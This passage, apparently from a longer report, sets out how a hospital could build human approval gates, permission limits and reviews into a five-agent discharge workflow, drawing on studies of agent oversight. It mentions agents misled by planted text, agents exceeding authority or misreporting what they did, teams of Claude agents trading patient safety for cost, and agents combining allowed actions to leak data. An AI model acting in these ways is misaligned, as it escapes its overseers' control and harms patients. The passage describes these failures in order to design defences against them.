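Neither study followed people who supervise agents. The Polish doctors still did the examinations themselves, and the programmers had an assistant that answered questions, not an agent that did the whole job. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets even less practice, so their skill could fall further. But a pharmacist who has worked out doses for 20 years may lose less in three months than a beginner.

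The hospital could measure this, but it would have to start before introducing the agent. It would ask pharmacists to calculate doses for a set of test cases without help, then repeat the test with similar cases a year later. If they got 90 percent right at first, the hospital would need about 490 answers each time to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 6 percentage points. With a few dozen answers, it could easily miss a loss as large as the one in the Polish clinics.

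## Building human decisions into a team of agents

A team of agents produces more work than one person can read, so whoever builds the team has to choose the few points at which a person decides. Suppose the hospital uses five agents to send patients home. A record agent reads the chart and drafts the discharge summary, a medication agent prepares the prescription, a scheduling agent books appointments and transport, and a messaging agent writes to the patient and the family doctor. The fifth agent is the orchestrator. The patient on the antibiotic is now well enough to leave but needs dialysis three times a week. The work might go like this:

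1. A doctor decides that the patient can go home and starts the workflow.
2. The orchestrator divides the discharge into tasks and puts them in order. The timing of the antibiotic depends on the dialysis sessions, for example, so the scheduling agent has to go before the medication agent.
3. The orchestrator gives each agent an instruction, the information it needs and permission to use certain tools.
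4. Each agent returns a result, along with any questions or doubts.
5. The orchestrator compares the results, sends back anything incomplete or contradictory, and combines the rest into a discharge package.
6. The agents carry out the remaining actions, such as sending the prescription to the pharmacy.

A person can set permissions before the work starts, edit the plan after step 2, approve an action or take over during the later steps, and review the result at the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found much the same sequence in interviews with 17 experienced developers about their coding agents. It sorts the developers' work into four kinds: setting limits in advance ("a priori control"), agreeing on a plan with the agent ("co-planning"), watching it run ("real-time monitoring") and checking the result afterwards ("post hoc review").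 These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what developers did before, during and after a task. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

### Permissions before the work starts

All 17 developers thought agents needed limits, but they put very different amounts of work into setting them. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on, as would be the case for most hospital staff.

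The developers mostly controlled their agents through prompts, but telling an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than making it unable to. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes oversight as "cooperative" when the designers have merely configured the agent to ask. Suppose the medication agent can place orders but is instructed to get the pharmacist's approval first. If it misreads the instructions, or opens a document containing text written to mislead it, it can place an order without approval. To enforce the approval requirement, the hospital would let the agent only propose orders, and the ordering system would place an order only if it held a matching approval from a pharmacist.

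In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) extend this principle to a whole team. A written specification lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and what each agent may do. Software that sits between the agents checks their interactions against the specification, so the limits don't depend on "any individual agent's self-restraint". Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of the main mechanisms, which shows that the idea can be implemented but not how many errors it would prevent on a ward.

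Enforcement also has to cover what agents pass to each other. Suppose the hospital bars the orchestrator from ordering opioids but allows the medication agent to order them. The orchestrator can then get an opioid ordered simply by asking, and its own limit means nothing. A safer rule for any sub-agent, meaning an agent that works for another, is:

sub-agent's authority = (authority of the agent above it) ∩ (authority the task needs)

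The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common". The first part stops a team from gaining permissions by delegating, however many layers of agents it has. The second limits the damage if one agent goes wrong. The scheduling agent gets access only to this patient's calendar, and any helper it creates can have access to at most that calendar. If a doctor stops the discharge, the hospital can also withdraw all permissions at once, because they come from the same grant.

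Under this rule, the orchestrator must hold the authority of the whole team, which makes it the most dangerous agent to get wrong. The hospital could reduce the danger by having ordinary software issue the permissions, which the orchestrator could then pass on but not use.

Agents can cause harm together even when each stays within its limits. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the example of reading a secret, writing it to a public file and publishing the file. Each action might look safe by itself. In the hospital, the record agent is allowed to read psychiatric notes, and the messaging agent is allowed to write to the patient's employer about sick leave. To prevent a leak, the hospital needs a rule about what the record agent can pass to the messaging agent, such as only the dates of absence.

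The hospital doesn't control other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish teams that one organisation governs, teams that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that interact on the open internet with no common authority. The five discharge agents belong to the first group, but a transport company's booking agent doesn't. The hospital can require approval before its own agent sends that company a patient's address, but not for what the company's agent does next.

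### Agreeing on a plan

Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their experiments, has an orchestrator that treats the user as a member of the team (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then shows a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message, and no work starts until the user accepts it. For example, someone who wants a laptop charger might see that the agent intends to search Amazon, and change that step because they know that only Microsoft sells the official one. A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible, but few users could check it.

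For the discharge, a nurse might read "Calculate the antibiotic dose from the latest kidney test" and add "Confirm the dialysis schedule first". This takes a few seconds, but correcting the prescription after the patient has gone home could take hours.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into planning so that they would have less to repair later. They split work into small pieces that they could test separately, and some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They found it hard to know how much detail to give the agent. One gave the example of asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would build in a stop at T, whereas a good programmer would have realised that the length of the break should be adjustable.

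Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four oversight strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Success depended partly on whether people recognised a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. Having the nurse edit the plan is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a check on the prescription itself.

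An accepted plan can also go out of date. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the formal task lists that coding agents wrote with the plans they described in their messages. Agreement between the two was only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the messages came after the agent had read the code and covered the next few steps in more detail. Someone who approves the task list has therefore not approved the later plan. The hospital could let the orchestrator reorder tasks but require a new acceptance whenever it adds an action that changes a medicine or sends information outside.

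### Pausing until someone answers

The developers rarely watched their agents work, beyond glancing at logs or noticing that a run was taking unusually long. When they found a problem midway, they often couldn't get the agent back on track and had to start again. Their tasks were small, which made watching less necessary, but people may watch less on larger tasks too. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise an agent less as they became more confident in it. One said that following it closely turned them from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". A hospital should therefore make the workflow stop automatically at important steps, rather than hope that someone notices a problem.

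LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, does this with what it calls an interrupt. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it, the program saves the state of the work when it reaches an interrupt and waits indefinitely. For the prescription, the steps would be:

1. The medication agent prepares the order.
2. The program calls the interrupt and sends the order and its evidence to the pharmacist's screen.
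3. LangGraph saves the state of the work, and this part of the discharge stops.
4. The pharmacist accepts, changes or refuses the order, perhaps hours later and on a different shift.
5. The program picks up the saved work, receives the pharmacist's answer and acts on it.

The pause can cause two problems. An older guide from LangChain warns that when the program resumes, it reruns the entire block of code that contained the interrupt. If that block first texts the patient that the prescription is on its way, the patient gets the text twice. The guide recommends putting the interrupt at the start of a block or in a block of its own. The patient's condition may also change while the program waits. If the pharmacist answers the next morning, after a new kidney test, the approval is based on old evidence. The hospital would need to add an expiry time and have ordinary software check for new results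 before it places the order.

An interrupt is therefore an approval gate. To make a veto window, the designers would have to add a timer that resumes the work.

Agents from different makers can pause for each other too. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for passing tasks between agents, a task can enter a state called "input-required", meaning the agent doing the work can't continue until the sender supplies something. The transport company's agent might use it to ask whether the patient needs a wheelchair. But the sender is the hospital's scheduling agent, which could answer from the chart or guess, so the pause doesn't guarantee that a person sees the question. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, make it easier for systems to work together but don't make delegation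 trustworthy.

The hospital therefore has to decide which questions must go to a person, and to whom. According to Microsoft's preliminary documentation, its computer-using agents send such requests to a specific person whom the organisation names in the settings. This prevents requests from going to a shared inbox that nobody reads, but a hospital would also need a substitute for when that person is off shift.

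In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agents at any time, take control of the web browser, and hand it back. The orchestrator can also give the user a step of the plan, but only to answer a question or to help after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, and they arrived at this rule by trying the system out because they had no clear measure of when to ask. The rule can't catch an agent that is wrong without obviously failing, so Magentic-UI separately requires the user's approval before an irreversible action.

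*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends designing the work so that fewer actions are irreversible. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, do a trial run, or move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The messaging agent could hold each letter in an outbox for ten minutes.

Gates on irreversible actions need not interrupt people often. Of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3 percent, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. The pattern would miss other irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and a discharge probably involves a larger share of these. Still, the figure suggests that an agent's most dangerous actions can be a small fraction of its work.

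### What an approval request should contain

A person who gets few requests has more time for each, but still has to be able to judge it. The pharmacist's request for the discharge prescription might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Prescribe half the usual dose of the antibiotic once a day for five days, starting tonight |
| Evidence | Kidney test from 7 a.m. today and the current dosing table, with links to both. Dialysis schedule: not found. |
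| Alternatives | Give the dose after each dialysis session. Use an antibiotic that the kidneys don't clear. Delay the discharge. |
| Uncertainty | A nurse's note mentions dialysis, but no agent has confirmed the times |
| Whether someone can undo it | Yes, until the pharmacy hands over the medicine at about 4 p.m. |

The request should state the exact action, because approval should cover only that action. If the request said "Finalise the patient's medicines", the pharmacist would be approving whatever the agent did next. The ordering system should also compare the order it receives with the one the pharmacist saw, and refuse it if anything has changed, even just the dose.

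The links let the pharmacist check the original records instead of the agent's description of them. Alternatives are useful because the best answer may be a third option, and a choice between only "accept" and "refuse" makes refusing look final. The agent should state its uncertainty as a specific missing fact, such as a dialysis schedule, because the pharmacist can do something about that but not about "87 percent confident". The last part shows how much care the decision needs and how long there is to correct it. A request should also state what will happen if nobody answers.

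Each part of the request has some support from the experiments on displays and traces, but no published experiment seems to have tested all five together. More detail sometimes made people's decisions worse, so the hospital should keep the text short and link to the rest. It could plant errors in test cases and remove one part of the request at a time to see which parts help pharmacists catch the errors.

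### Reviewing the finished work

The developers talked about post hoc review more than any other kind of oversight. Some read every line of code that other people would depend on, while one was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. They found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. When they asked for a correction, they often had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts as well. To save time, they took four shortcuts:

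- **Trusting the plan.** They treated the plan as a true account of what the agent had done. One developer looked at the plan and the end result, and didn't care what happened in between.
- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes. One had the agent draw diagrams to make this easier.
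- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One developer released a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything. That is fair, but the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. The first shortcut is risky because coding agents abandon about a quarter of their planned steps. The last shortcut means people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. For example, a doctor who has never prescribed a transplant drug is more likely to accept the agent's dose and less likely to notice if it is wrong.

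The hospital can make some of these shortcuts safer. Ordinary software could mark a planned step as done only if the log contains a matching action, and send prescriptions for unfamiliar drugs to a specialist. This would help with failures that staff are unlikely to spot. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate to them, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The 73 experienced users who rated these failures considered the more severe ones harder to notice, though their ratings are opinions and don't measure what people catch. Users who had already experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who hadn't, so showing staff real examples during training may help.

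### Doubts that disappear between agents

Suppose the record agent finds the nurse's note and reports, "Possible dialysis, schedule not found." The orchestrator condenses the chart for the medication agent to "Kidney function reduced, otherwise stable." The medication agent looks up the right dose for a patient who isn't on dialysis, and the pharmacist receives a request that shows no uncertainty. Every agent has done roughly what it was told, but the orchestrator's summary left out the possible dialysis, which would have made the pharmacist stop.

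A single agent's report leaves out most of what the agent did. In a team, each agent may work from another's summary, so more is lost with each summary. If each summary had an 80 percent chance of keeping a doubt, the chance that the doubt would remain after three summaries would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The hospital could have each agent record its doubts in a separate list instead of in its summaries. Other agents could add to the list but not edit existing entries, and ordinary software would copy the list into the approval request. An agent could suggest an answer to a doubt, but only a person or a check against the dialysis system could close it. The list would still miss any doubt that no agent raised, for example because the record agent never opened the nurse's note.

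### Finding out which agent went wrong

If the patient gets the wrong dose, the hospital will want to know which agent to fix. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive step as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and notes that a failed run can contain several. In the discharge, the error might have been prevented if the record agent had found the schedule, the orchestrator had passed on the doubt, or the medication agent had asked about dialysis. Researchers usually look for the earliest decisive step.

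AI models are not yet good at finding it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave 12 models the transcripts of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. These were the best results that any model achieved:

| | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
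| Named the right agent | 67% | 82% |
| Named the right step | 52% | 39% |

The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts. If those were the sizes, the 39 percent would be 11 of 28, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 24 to 58 percent. Identifying the agent at fault gives the hospital a useful start, but an agent may act many times in one discharge, and a repair usually depends on knowing which action was wrong.

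The models may have information that doesn't appear in their answers. On the short transcripts, one small model named the right step at most 14 percent of the time when asked, but a probe trained on its internal activity found the step 48 percent of the time. The researchers raised the model's own score to 30 percent by strengthening the connection between the parts that seemed to locate the error and the parts that wrote the answer. This is promising for developers, who have access to their models' internal activity.

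People also find it hard to identify which agent caused a failure, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that human annotators often disagree. It is therefore better to have software record, from the start, exactly what each agent receives and returns. Investigators can then correct one step in a copy of the case, rerun the rest several times, and check whether the dose comes out right. They should fix both the earliest error and the later step that should have caught it. Identifying these steps does not settle who is accountable to the patient. The hospital should decide that before it starts using the agents.

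### When each agent leaves safety to the others

A team can also fail because no agent checks the work as a whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people, as when each bystander at an emergency expects someone else to help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In the main experiment, either a single agent or a team of agents (one project manager and eight coders) built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The program could not meet both, so the agents had to choose which to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had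 sepsis. The program could treat at most 14 patients within the budget, and so catch at most half the cases. To catch 95 percent, it had to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that could spread misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models don't always have larger gaps. A hospital can't predict how a team will behave by testing its agents one at a time.

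The researchers then tried several changes to the team. They also estimated how much of each improvement remained after allowing for whether any agent had tested the finished program, found harm to patients and tried to fix it:

| Compared with the basic team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after allowing for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
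| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. Most of the benefit of having one disappears in the last column, which suggests that the role worked by getting an agent to test the program and deal with what it found. The project manager's document setting out safety requirements for everyone didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the program.

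Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across models. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models, and the document alone helped modestly and inconsistently. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, so a second agent may not be an adequate check on the first.

The explanation is less certain than the gap, because testing and fixing accounted for it much less clearly in the recommender task. An AI model used the transcripts to judge what the agents had done, and all the teams used Claude. The researchers also treated the single agent's choice as the target, which is reasonable, but that choice may not be the right balance between cost and safety.

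For the discharge, the hospital could have a sixth agent check the whole package against the patient's record. The orchestrator would also give every agent a short list of requirements, such as "Confirm the dialysis schedule before prescribing any drug that the kidneys clear." The sixth agent should be able to hold a discharge but not rewrite a prescription. The safety lead in the experiment had more power than that, so the sixth agent might help less. Its objections should go to a named person, because an AI safety lead can't answer to the patient for problems that the other agents ignore.

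### Choosing a control for each action

The right control depends on how much judgement an action needs, how much harm a mistake could do, and how long someone has to reverse it. For this hospital, a reasonable first version would be:

| Action | Agent | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the patient can go home | record | advice only | The doctor has examined the patient, and the chart can't hold everything that matters |
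| Decide whether to restart a blood thinner | medication | advice only | The risks of bleeding and clotting have to be weighed for this patient |
| Read the chart and draft the summary | record | free action | It changes nothing, and the permission covers only one patient |
| Issue the discharge prescription | medication | approval gate | A wrong dose is hard to correct once the patient is at home |
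| Book a routine clinic visit | scheduling | free action | Anyone can move it later |
| Move a dialysis session | scheduling | approval gate | A missed session is dangerous, and another patient may take the old slot |
| Book transport home | scheduling | veto window of 15 minutes | The ward can cancel without charge, while waiting for an answer could lose the last vehicle |
| Order a routine blood test for next week | medication | veto window until the evening | An unnecessary test does less harm than a forgotten one |
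| Text the patient the time of a booked visit | messaging | free action | Software fills in a fixed message from the booking, and a second text can correct it |
| Send the summary to the family doctor | messaging | approval gate | Private information leaves the hospital, and another doctor will act on it |

The scheduling agent appears under three different controls, so one setting for each agent would be too crude. A veto window suits transport and the blood test because going ahead is the better default if nobody responds. It suits the prescription poorly because the pharmacist might just be too busy to respond. A veto window also needs someone who will see the notice in time, so the hospital should replace it with an approval gate when the ward has nobody assigned to watch.

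An ordinary discharge would then need two approvals, one for the prescription and one for the summary. With 30 discharges a day and three minutes for each approval, this would take three hours of staff time a day. If each discharge involved 40 actions that all needed approval, spending three minutes on each would take 60 hours a day, and staff would approve most of the requests without reading them properly.

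If the pharmacist is away, the patient could go home without the antibiotic, so the request should go to the on-call pharmacist after 30 minutes. The system should never approve the request automatically when time runs out.

Before using the workflow on real patients, the hospital could run it on copies of old cases and plant a doubt about dialysis in the record agent's results. If the doubt doesn't reach the pharmacist's screen, the approval gate is in the right place, but the pharmacist lacks the information needed to make it useful.
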